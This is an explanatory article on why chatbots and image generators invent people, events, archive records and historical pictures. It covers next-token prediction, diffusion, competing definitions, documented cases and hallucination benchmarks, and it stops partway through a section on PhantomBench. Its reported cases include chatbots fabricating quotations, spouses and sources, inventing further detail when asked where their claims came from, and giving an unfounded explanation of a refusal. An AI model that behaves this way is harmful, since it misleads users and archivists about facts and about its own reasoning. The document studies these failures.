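# Why AI Chatbots and Image Generators Invent People, Events and Historical Pictures

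## How chatbots and image generators produce their output, and what counts as hallucination

Chatbots answer written requests in ordinary language, and image generators turn written descriptions into pictures. Both sometimes make things up. For example, a chatbot may give a career and a date of death for a general who never existed, and an image generator may put spectacles on a Roman senator. Researchers usually call this hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large AI systems behind these products, applies the word to text, images, video and audio.

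*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when three popular chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama gave a third title, from MIT in 2007. All three titles sound plausible for a computer scientist, but none is correct, and the dissertation actually dates from 2001.

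### How a chatbot writes

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A simple routine picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the routine picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

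Suppose someone asks what year General Aldous Fenwright died, though no such general existed, and the answer so far reads "General Fenwright died in". In most written text, a year or a place follows words like these, so years and places get high probabilities, and the routine picks, say, 1864. "1864" is now part of the text and makes some continuations more likely, such as a battle of the American Civil War. A few dozen tokens later, the answer has described the general's wound, widow and grave, and every token was a reasonable continuation of the ones before it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, calls this a snowball effect and attributes part of it to a mismatch between training, where the model predicts each token from existing, correct text, and use, where it builds on its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

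The model learns these probabilities in training, which begins with pretraining. Engineers run the model over a very large body of text, have it predict each next token, and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. The resulting base model continues any text in a plausible way but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Truth affects this process only indirectly. People write true sentences more often than chance would produce them, so true continuations tend to be likely, but training on a false sentence raises its probability just as training on a true one does. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, conclude that factual mistakes are usually not bugs in the ordinary sense. A system that works by general patterns will make mistakes on content that fits those patterns badly, such as the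 death date of an obscure person.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Engineers first train it on example answers. People or other programs then rate the model's own answers, and training uses these ratings as rewards to make the highly rated kinds more likely. At this stage a model can learn to abstain, which means declining to answer, saying it does not know, or saying that the thing asked about does not seem to exist. Whether it learns this depends on what the engineers reward. Kalai and colleagues compare the tests developers use to rank their models to a school exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so that a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

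Decoding is the routine that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Chatbots often draw at random from the more likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, because the result reads more like human writing. Settings such as temperature control how often less likely tokens are picked. The same question can therefore get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

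Researchers disagree about whether generating text one token at a time causes hallucinations. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, expects hallucinations to persist for as long as next-token prediction does. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting any model to the distribution of language, although a particular design can add more. They write that generating one token at a time matters no more, statistically, than the fact that people speak one word at a time. If they are right, a program that produced whole paragraphs at once would still make up facts such as birthdays.

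### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most image generators work differently. *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, as the dominant method for turning text into pictures. A diffusion model starts with random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes it in many small steps until a picture is left.

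The training is simpler than the result would suggest. As *Spherical Dense Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2025) and *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) describe it, engineers take a real picture and mix noise into it:

noisy picture = a × original picture + b × random noise

At the first step a is close to 1 and b is close to 0. By the last step a is close to 0 and b is close to 1 (a² + b² is always 1), and practically nothing of the original remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the picture's caption, and estimates the noise. Engineers then adjust the network to reduce the difference between its estimate and the noise they added.

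To make a new picture, the software runs the steps in reverse, starting from a canvas of pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise, even though this time there is no original picture underneath. The software subtracts some of that noise and feeds the slightly cleaner canvas back into the network for the next step. In the classic version, which *Guidance Matters* (2026) describes, the software also adds a little fresh noise after each subtraction. The canvas after the last step is the finished picture.

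The prompt, which is the user's written description, steers every step. A separate component turns the words into numbers, and these enter the network through links that engineers call cross-attention, so that the estimate for "a cavalry officer" differs from the estimate for "a teapot". Many systems then exaggerate the difference. In classifier-free guidance, the technique that *How Much To Guide* (2025) builds on, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software combines them:

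final estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With w at 1 this is just the estimate with the prompt. A larger w pushes the picture harder towards the words. (Mathematicians often treat these noise estimates as a "score function".)

Some image generators do not use diffusion. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts models that handle both text and pictures into three groups. Some divide pictures into tokens and predict them one after another, as a chatbot does with words. Others use a single network for both text and pictures but make the picture by diffusion. In the rest, a model that handles text and images processes the request and passes its results to a separate diffusion model. An explanation of invention based on diffusion therefore may not apply to every image generator.

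Neither the token loop nor the denoising loop includes a step that checks its output against a record of facts, such as which generals existed or when a device was invented. Developers can add a check, most often a web search whose results go into the text that the model continues, but the output can still be wrong if the results are unreliable. Shao recounts that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, a feature that writes answers to searches, cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact.

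### What counts as hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed as researchers have applied the term to different tasks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it from research on machine translation, where in 2019 it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on automatic summaries then used it for any detail that the source document did not support, even a true one. They also distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example of an intrinsic hallucination in which an article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. Once chatbots began answering questions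 without a source document, the word came to cover fluent falsehoods in general.

In a broad sense that covers both text and images, a hallucination is output that presents something false or unsupported as fact, or an image that shows something the training images and the request rule out. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a whole person, event, document or scene, rather than getting a detail wrong about a real one. Cossio similarly distinguishes incorrect facts from fabricated entities (specific named things, such as a person, a battle or a book). Five cases illustrate these distinctions.

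| Output | Hallucination? | Fabrication? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong birth year for a real general | Yes | No, the general existed |
| An invented general, presented as real | Yes | Yes |
| A false claim repeated from a source | Yes | No, somebody else made it up |
| A short story the user asked for | No | No |
| A fake photograph the user asked for | No | No |

The third case is contested. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's training data do not support. This definition excludes falsehoods the model picked up in training but includes lucky guesses. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, likewise describe a chatbot that repeats errors from its training data as merely misinformed. The distinction is reasonable, since these errors have a different cause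 and a different remedy, which is better sources. But a person who reads about the bees is misled either way, and an outsider testing a commercial chatbot can seldom search its training data to tell which kind of error it made. It makes more sense to count the bees as a hallucination and keep "fabrication" for what the system itself made up.

Liu and colleagues argue that calling a statement false presupposes a reference world, the body of facts used to check it. Suppose a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It may answer that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. When a user asks for a story about General Fenwright, the story is the reference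 world, so his victories are not errors. If the same description of him appears in a list of real Civil War generals, it is a fabrication.

Liu and colleagues use a definition that is stricter than the broad one in one respect, because it counts only claims that are false in the reference world. In one of their examples, a model is given a document stating that Freedonia, the made-up country of a Marx Brothers film, is fictional and has no real capital. If the model names a capital, it hallucinates. If it adds that two million people live there, they mark that claim "unknown", since nobody has specified the imaginary country's population. The broad definition counts the population claim as well, because the model presents the figure as fact without any basis. The difference matters for invented history because much of what a chatbot might write about a nonexistent general is impossible to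 check.

Whether a fake photograph counts as a hallucination also depends on what the user asked for. Napoleon died before photography began, so no real photograph of him at Waterloo can exist, but an image generator that produces one on request has done what the user asked. A wristwatch on Napoleon would be an anachronism, an object that doesn't belong to the period, and it would be a hallucination unless the user asked for it. If someone then posts the picture as a find from an archive, that person, not the image generator, is deceiving people.

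Hallucinations are hard to count partly because definitions differ on whether to include hedged errors, such as a wrong answer phrased as "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1864". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that these should not count, because the hedge warns the reader. They reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own paper had done so. A hallucination rate, the share of a system's answers that are hallucinations, therefore means little unless the definition is given.

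### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Many people dislike the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive, though they admit that fewer people know the word. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is more neutral and more considerate towards people with mental illness. De Boer and colleagues would call a chatbot's errors confabulations but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition programs that transcribe words nobody spoke, because those programs receive a signal they can misread.

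"Confabulation" now has conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as a random number can change the answer. Its example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the right target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that persist through every rewording and every decoding setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", so the sotorasib error would not count as a confabulation under their definition.

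A group of philosophers at the University of Glasgow prefers the term "bullshit" to "hallucination". They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech produced with indifference to truth. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that ChatGPT produces convincing text without trying to represent the world, so it is bullshitting even when what it says is true. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* replies that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index", and reports that this indifference rises with post-training on human ratings. This differs from the Glasgow claim, because if all of a chatbot's output is bullshit by design, it is hard to see how training could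 produce more of it.

Pantsar and Fabry would drop all three terms. They point out that hallucination is a matter of perception, whereas a chatbot produces language, and that confabulation, in the relevant sense, requires a personal past to misremember. They ask what anybody would lose by simply speaking of mistakes. Perhaps not much, but "hallucination" is so well established that Liu and colleagues call it unrealistic to replace it, and the word does no harm as long as nobody takes it to imply senses or a mind. Calling a false answer a hallucination does suggest that something went wrong on that occasion, but the Glasgow philosophers are right that the same loop produces both true and false answers.

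### The kinds of evidence

Why these systems invent, and how often, are questions that researchers have approached from several directions.

- Reports from use, such as court filings that cite nonexistent cases, can settle whether inventions reach the public and what they look like. They cannot give a rate, because nobody counts the answers that caused no trouble.
- Controlled tests can give one. Researchers make up people or events, ask chatbots about them and count the replies that play along. The figure holds for those questions and those models, and models change quickly.
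- Mathematical theory addresses whether some amount of invention is unavoidable. The answer is only as good as the assumptions about the training text and the model.
- Experiments on training and decoding come closest to showing causes in text, since the experimenter changes one thing and measures what happens to the errors.
- By inspecting a model's internal numbers while it answers, researchers can look for the point at which a question about an unknown name turns into an invented biography instead of an abstention.
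- With image generators, experimenters can choose the training pictures themselves, and so know for certain that a shape or combination in the output was not among them. Tests of historical scenes ask something else: how often does the past come out wrong?
- Trials of remedies measure whether a change reduces invention, and at what price. A chatbot that abstains from every question never hallucinates.

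## Reports from use: invented people, events, archive records and photographs

Most reports of chatbots making things up come from people who asked a question and happened to know the answer. Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, asked one that almost nobody else could answer. For several years he has given his students a paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl he calls Setsuko S. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, Sand translated the paragraph himself, and the text is not online. In spring 2026 an odd misquotation in a student's paper made him wonder whether a language model had picked up his translation. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) recounts asking three chatbots what Setsuko S. said in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1944.

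Google's Gemini Pro replied that Setsuko was a typist for a company on Saipan, and summarised her account of the battle in several paragraphs. It gave the diary's opening words as "Now begins our cave life". Sand found that phrase in popular accounts of the battle, which take it from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier. ChatGPT supplied several lines of invented quotation. Only DeepSeek replied that it knew of no public record of such a diary. When Sand asked Gemini and ChatGPT for their sources, both added more detail to what they had made up.

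The real Setsuko never went to Saipan. She had been evacuated to the Japanese countryside, where she went to school and worked in an aircraft factory. She wrote the entry more than a month after the battle, in response to a newspaper story about Japanese civilians who had killed themselves on the island. She ends it by hoping to be no weaker than the women who died there. In Gemini's version she moves from pride to disillusionment, so a student who trusted it would have come away with nearly the opposite of what Setsuko wrote.

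Sand's question did not mention a battle or place the diarist on the island. He thinks the chatbots added both details because most English text connecting Japan with Saipan is about the battle. His explanation fits how language models continue text, but he put only a few questions to three products, and he is wary of generalizing from DeepSeek's better answer.

### Invented spouses, careers and experts

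Living people can check what chatbots say about them. Ben Fritz, an editor at the Wall Street Journal, asked several chatbots whom he was married to, and they named a tennis influencer, a woman in Iowa and a writer he had never met. In *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*, Al-Sibai describes asking chatbots the same question about friends and colleagues at the technology site Futurism.

The strangest result concerned her friend Rax King, a writer. Al-Sibai asked ChatGPT in several different wordings who King's spouse was, and it repeatedly named "Levon Honkers". Its third answer added that Honkers had turned 44 the previous November. Honkers does not exist. ChatGPT apparently took the name from "rax 'levon honkers' king", a display name King had used on Twitter for some time as a private joke. King does have a husband, whom she often mentions online. Gemini's answer mentioned the columnist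 Danny Lavery, who knows King only slightly, and when King asked Gemini herself, it answered that she was single.

Several of the other invented spouses also seem to come from the person's own name. Al-Sibai, who is unmarried, got Ahmad Durak Sibai, a Syrian painter born in 1935 who seems to have died in the 1980s. Her colleague Frank Landymore got an Austrian composer with the same surname. The token loop seems to explain these cases, since the question calls for a name, and a name that often appears near the person's own is a likely continuation. It doesn't explain every case. The art director's husband was just "Bill", and two colleagues who are each married to other people were presented as a couple.

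Anthropic's chatbot Claude mostly declined to answer, and Gemini and ChatGPT sometimes declined too. Al-Sibai says Claude declined because it is trained to express uncertainty when it lacks an answer. If so, whether a chatbot invents a husband depends partly on its post-training, since the language models behind all these products could complete the sentence with a name.

Early versions of ChatGPT also invented details in biographies of real people. A columnist for Prospect repeatedly asked it for his own biography, and it kept giving him a master's degree from Harvard or a doctorate from MIT. He has taught at both universities but has only a bachelor's degree. It credited friends who tried it with prizes they had never won, and several computer scientists with a Nobel prize, which does not exist in their subject. It gave nearly everyone a spouse and two children, including people who were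 single. Some of the biographies also included the subject's premature death.

The columnist has a reasonable explanation for why these errors follow a pattern. People write biographies mostly about the successful, those who mention their families tend to be happy with them, and many biographies are obituaries, so a typical life story contains prizes, children and a death. Missing information does not easily explain one of the errors, however. When he questioned ChatGPT's claim that a divorced friend was married, it replied that she had announced her divorce on her blog in 2019. The model could produce the right fact when prompted, but it had still given her the usual family in her biography.

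Invented people also turn up as experts in the news. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, listed five supposed EFF staff members whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted over two months. He says in a post under Techdirt's *hallucinations* tag that none of them exists. An employer can easily check whether someone works for it, but it cannot see how the articles were produced. A language model may have added the experts unprompted, or somebody may have told it to include a quotation from the EFF. Richman leaves both possibilities open when he writes of sites "hallucinating or fabricating" EFF personnel.

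### Invented atrocities and testimony

*AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, describes how ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis and their collaborators carried out campaigns of mass murder by drowning Jews in rivers and lakes. Makhortykh states that no such campaigns took place. He thinks the model based them on the "Holocaust by bullets", an established term for the mass shootings. The invented phrase has the same form as the real one, so a reader who has heard of the shootings has little reason to doubt it.

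When asked about the 1941 massacres of Jews at Liubar in Ukraine, Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, repeated details from the much better known massacre at Babyn Yar in Kyiv. Little about the Liubar massacres is available online. Bard's answer was wrong about how the victims died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part in the killing. On other occasions, Bard made up eyewitness quotations to support its distorted accounts.

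Makhortykh attributes such errors to "data voids", subjects on which a system has too little information. The Liubar case fits this explanation, since the system substituted the better documented massacre for the obscure one. Language seems to matter too. In a 2023 study that Makhortykh cites, researchers gave chatbots 74 prompts, in different languages, about the Holocaust in Ukraine. Bard declined to answer 1% of them in English and more than 30% in Russian, while ChatGPT made the most factual errors in Ukrainian. Both chatbots have changed a great deal since then.

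Chatbots can also misidentify famous texts. Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, describes giving Gemini a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and asking for a source analysis, the standard historian's exercise of establishing who wrote a text, when and why. Gemini attributed the passage to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and based its interpretation on that. Waddington, who teaches at the University of Leeds, recognised the passage. A data void is an unlikely explanation, because few twentieth-century books have attracted more commentary.

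In court, an invention of this kind can affect someone's liberty. A defence lawyer in New Mexico appealed against a murder conviction with a brief that relied on witnesses who did not exist. According to NetForLawyers, a legal-education site, the brief also attributed fictional testimony to at least one real witness. The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026) reports that the lawyer said he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. The state's Supreme Court held him in contempt. The error was easy to prove because the official trial transcript shows who testified.

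### Archive records that do not exist

Researchers all over the world consult the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s records of wars and relief work. In its *Important notice* on archival references, the ICRC warns that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, which both sound like things the Red Cross would have.

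The ICRC overstates the problem when it says that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. DeepSeek indicated that it had no information when Sand asked about the diary, and Claude did the same for most of Al-Sibai's questions. But chatbots don't do this reliably, which is a problem for archivists because an invented catalogue number looks just like a real one.

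Sarah Falls, who is in charge of helping researchers at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that by the library's estimate ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Some of these ask for books, articles or documents that do not exist, but Falls gives no number for them. The 15% estimate covers all questions written by ChatGPT, including any that ask for real documents, so it is not a hallucination rate.

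Falls adds that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record does not exist. A published book leaves traces, such as copies in other libraries, catalogue entries, reviews and a publisher's list. If all of these are missing, the book is almost certainly imaginary. But a letter or diary may exist in a single copy. The archive may have catalogued only the box that contains it, and somebody may have put it back in the wrong box. The ICRC notes that the citation may also be incomplete, or the document may be in another institution.

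A made-up calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of the doubtful requests a librarian receives are for real items, and that a catalogue search finds 99% of real books but only 40% of real letters. The search finds nothing. The chance that the item is real after all is

chance real = (share real × share missed) ÷ (share real × share missed + share invented)

For the book this is (0.5 × 0.01) ÷ (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5), or about 1%. For the letter it is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 37.5%. After the same failed search, the book almost certainly doesn't exist, but the letter still could. To find out more about the letter, someone has to go through the boxes, which may take days, and even then it might be somewhere else.

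According to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*, Falls suggests that people seem not to believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist. The ICRC has had to state that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose which ones came from AI. It will also probably limit the time its staff spend on verification. Such a limit is understandable, but it means some genuine documents with garbled references will not be found.

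Chatbots can also deny that real sources exist. Waddington was trying to date *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. ChatGPT first named the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author instead of Ernst Hiemer. It then pointed her to a mention of the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister. She checked the diary and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. A chatbot's claim that a source does not exist therefore needs checking as much as a claim that one does, although few people will look for something after being told it isn't there.

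Chatbots can also give very good leads. Múlt-kor's *A történetírás jövőjét is kétségessé teheti a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra took 20 minutes to identify the unknown artist of an 1808 sketchbook from colonial Canada. A footnote in a 2014 dissertation led it to the archived journals of a Viscount Chabot. Mark Humphries, a Canadian historian who was testing the system, then confirmed the result from archival sources. The ICRC's problem cases also begin with a chatbot referring somebody to an obscure manuscript, but Humphries was able to find the dissertation, the footnote and the journals.

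### Photographs that people order and errors that nobody orders

KANW (2026) reported that in August 2026 two New Mexico judges gave state legislators two examples of why courts need rules for AI. One was the brief with the invented witnesses, and the other was an Arizona family that had used AI to recreate a dead relative so that he could address the court. The family got what it asked for, whereas the lawyer wanted a summary and got people who never existed. This distinction matters even more for pictures of the past, because most of the false ones in circulation seem to have been made on purpose.

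The largest body of evidence concerns Nazi concentration camps. In January 2026, German memorials and researchers published an open letter about a surge of entirely invented scenes from the camps and their liberation (Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026). Possin then tried to describe this material systematically in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*. ("AI slop" is a common term for cheaply made AI content that people post in bulk.) His report, completed in August 2026, covers 50 pictures and 50 videos that appeared on Facebook between 1 June and 7 August.

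Possin began by searching Facebook for Neuengamme, a camp near Hamburg, and took every AI-made post he found from the period. He filled the rest of the sample with posts from general searches for concentration camps and posts that Facebook's algorithm suggested. To keep the sample varied, he avoided taking too many posts from the same account, and the final 100 posts came from 60 accounts. Only 15 are set in Neuengamme, and most of the others are set in better-known camps, above all Auschwitz. He calls the sample exploratory and notes that it is not random.

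Many of the posts tell uplifting stories. Prisoners help or comfort one another in 33% of all posts, and grateful prisoners meet their liberators in 28%. Portraits of single prisoners make up 30%, and 24% focus on children or teenagers. Perpetrators are the focus of 18%, dead or badly injured prisoners appear in 11%, and forced labour appears in 10%. A post can belong to several of these groups. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down.

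The posts also share a standard look. Striped clothing appears in 81% of them, barbed wire or fences in 69% and the outside of wooden barracks in 65%. Sixty-one are in black and white. The captions are typically about a hundred words long and give places and dates, and 36% tell the story of a particular prisoner, usually unnamed. Possin could not establish whether these people existed, so some captions may attach an invented picture to a real victim, while in others the victim may be invented too.

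Meta, which owns Facebook, had labelled 34% of the 100 posts as AI-made, including 26 of the 50 pictures but only 8 of the 50 videos. Adding the labels that accounts had put on their own posts raises the total to 44%. About 40% carried no hint that they were AI-made, even counting watermarks and critical comments from users. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 100 would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points around the 34%. Possin also does not explain how he recognised unlabelled posts as AI-made. If he went by appearance, his sample is missing the most convincing fakes, and the true share that Meta labels could be even lower. The gap between pictures and videos is wide enough that it probably reflects a real difference, at least for posts like these.

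Each post reaches few people. Half had 115 likes or fewer, and the most popular had 2,307. Possin thinks the harm comes from the number of posts. eWeek's *AI-Generated Holocaust Images Flood Social Media, Causing Pain and Distorting History* reports that a BBC investigation traced many such posts to people in Pakistan and other countries who earn money from Facebook traffic. One of them told the BBC that a page with hundreds of thousands of followers can earn up to $1,000 a month, and that history reliably attracts visitors. The accounts can easily change their identity. Whispers of History, a page that the Dachau memorial named as a source of fakes, had two earlier names in less than two years, according to Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook*.

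A fake camp scene made on request, like the photograph of Napoleon at Waterloo, is not a hallucination, but it can contain errors that the user didn't ask for. Prisoners speak English in 16% of Possin's videos and German in only 4%. The maker of a video may have wanted English for an English-speaking audience, or the generator may have defaulted to it. Deep mud appears in 45 posts, and Possin suggests that it comes either from the training pictures or from an attempt at drama. Choosing between these explanations would require the prompts, but he could be sure that the caption contained one in only two of the 100 posts. In 2024, Google's Gemini put people of various ethnicities into German uniforms of the Second World War, and those errors were easier to classify because users published their requests.

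The distortion in a photograph shown at a museum in Liyang, in eastern China, was almost certainly unwanted. The photograph, with a caption dating it to the 1980s, showed a gravestone with twisted, unreadable lettering. In June 2026 a visitor to the exhibition, which was about the city's past, posted it online as an AI-generated picture. *溧阳市博物馆一张展出照片被指系AI生成 文旅部门人员回应* (张, 2026) reports conflicting answers from the three institutions involved. A museum employee told the reporter, Zhang Qi, that the original was blurry and that somebody had processed it, but did not know how. The city's culture and tourism bureau said the trade union federation that organised the exhibition had restored scans of old photographs with AI, which had distorted the text. At the federation, one employee knew nothing about it and another said it was "not AI". The museum took the photograph down.

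The bureau's account seems the most likely, because it is specific and embarrasses the authorities who gave it. It also fits the damage, since a restoration program has to fill in detail that a blurry scan lacks, and it can produce strokes that look like Chinese characters without forming any. If so, the software hallucinated the inscription on a real gravestone. Though minor, the case is more awkward for archives than an invented camp scene, which a historian can reject entirely. A restored photograph is mostly genuine, and without the original scan nobody can tell which parts the software added.

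Chatbots don't reliably help people tell real content from fake. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several of them about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images, and more than one gave misinformation, even after Full Fact had published its own checks. A chatbot can therefore mistakenly vouch for an image that someone deliberately faked. Chatbots can also misdescribe genuine pictures. One told Waddington that a group of figures on an antisemitic German election poster were idealised "Aryans", when they were caricatures of Jewish politicians.

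### Why case reports cannot give a rate or a cause

Like other reports from use, these cases cannot show how often invention happens, and the people who reported them did not choose their questions at random. Al-Sibai chose her question because it was already known to produce nonsense. Waddington works on Nazi Germany, a subject on which chatbots often refuse to answer or make mistakes. Choosing questions this way makes invention look more common than it is.

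The reports also leave out inventions that nobody noticed, which biases them the other way. Sand, King and Waddington all noticed the inventions they reported because they already knew the truth. Waddington remarks that such failures are visible only to the people who least need the tool. A student who believed Setsuko the typist was real would have had nothing to report. Since the size of neither bias is known, the reports cannot give a lower or an upper limit on how often inventions occur.

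The causes are almost as uncertain. Most of the explanations are that a chatbot fills a gap with whatever is common or close at hand, such as the famous battle, the better known massacre or the display name. This is a good explanation and fits how language models work. But people applied it after seeing the answers, and it could explain nearly any answer. If Gemini had placed Setsuko among the honeymooners who visited Saipan after the war, one could have said that tourism is also common in texts about the island. The explanation also fits some cases badly. King told Al-Sibai that there is plenty of information online about her marriage, yet Gemini called her single.

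A proper test would change one thing at a time, such as by asking about a diarist with an English name, or about King after she had dropped "levon honkers" from her profile and the company had retrained the model without it. Outsiders can run the first test but not the second, because only the company can retrain a commercial model. None of the people who reported these cases ran either test.

Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't help. In April 2026 ChatGPT refused Waddington's request for a picture of a German soldier in 1940 but made one for 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. When she asked why, it replied that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology. This explanation makes no historical sense, and ChatGPT produced it by the same process of choosing likely tokens.

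## Tests that ask chatbots about people and events that never existed

Checking what a chatbot writes about a real general is slow because somebody has to compare every date and battle with a source, which may itself be wrong. If the general never existed, any description of him is a fabrication, so the grader only has to decide whether the chatbot described him or abstained. Researchers can also put thousands of such questions to many models and change the wording of a question while keeping its subject the same, neither of which Sand could do with one diary and a few questions.

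These tests have two weaknesses. An invented name may belong to something real, so researchers should search for it in a large body of text. A model that declines to answer every question also gets a perfect score, so the test should include questions about things that do exist.

### Meetings that could not have happened

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 language models to describe meetings between well-known people whose lifetimes did not overlap. One request was to describe the famous meeting between James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, and the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who was born 25 years after Watt died. The researchers made 1,500 such requests by pairing people from a list of 400. Another language model, Llama-2 70B, judged the replies. A reply counted as a hallucination if it confirmed the meeting or otherwise failed to abstain.

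GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B invented practically no meetings. GPT-3.5 invented them in 4% of its replies, Mistral 7B in 68% and Alpaca 7B in 87%. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.) When the researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, they agreed with 83. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little, but judging errors can't explain a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B.

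Size doesn't explain it well either, since Llama-2 7B never invented a meeting, while the larger Llama-2 13B invented one 27% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues suspect that the developers of the GPT and Llama models put more effort into post-training.

All of these models are now old. Even the best of them did worse when nothing in the request was obviously impossible. The researchers also asked for scholarly references to support false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of these requests, and about a third of the titles were missing from Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers.

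Ravichander and colleagues also searched training text to find out where the inventions came from. They distinguished three types of error:

- **Type A:** the training text contains the correct fact, but the model gets it wrong anyway.
- **Type B:** the training text contains the false claim, or a true one that misleads out of context.
- **Type C:** the training text contains neither, and the model makes something up.

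Hardly any text states that Watt never met Nietzsche, so the researchers needed rougher criteria for the meetings. They counted a meeting as Type B if both names appeared in the same document, which might have led the model to connect them. They counted it as Type A if the text gave both people's dates of birth and death, because the model could have used these to work out that they never met. If either person's dates were missing, it was Type C. They applied these criteria to 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

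So the models were mostly not repeating stories that someone else had written. Depending on the model, however, between 38% and 72% of the invented software package names, which were missing from the official index, did appear in the training text, for instance as the name of a file in someone's own project.

Of the three models that invented the meetings, only OLMo has published training data, so the tracing is less certain for the two Llama models. For those, the researchers searched C4, a public collection of web pages, and a story missing from C4 may still have been in the text that Meta used.

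### How PhantomBench invents things

A model can tell from their dates alone that Watt and Nietzsche never met, but it can't use dates to rule out the "Dock Hill miners' strike", an invented event that could have happened. Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 names like this one in *PHANTOMBENCH*. Of these, 25,510 are entities, mostly events such as battles, elections, accidents and festivals, and 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law.

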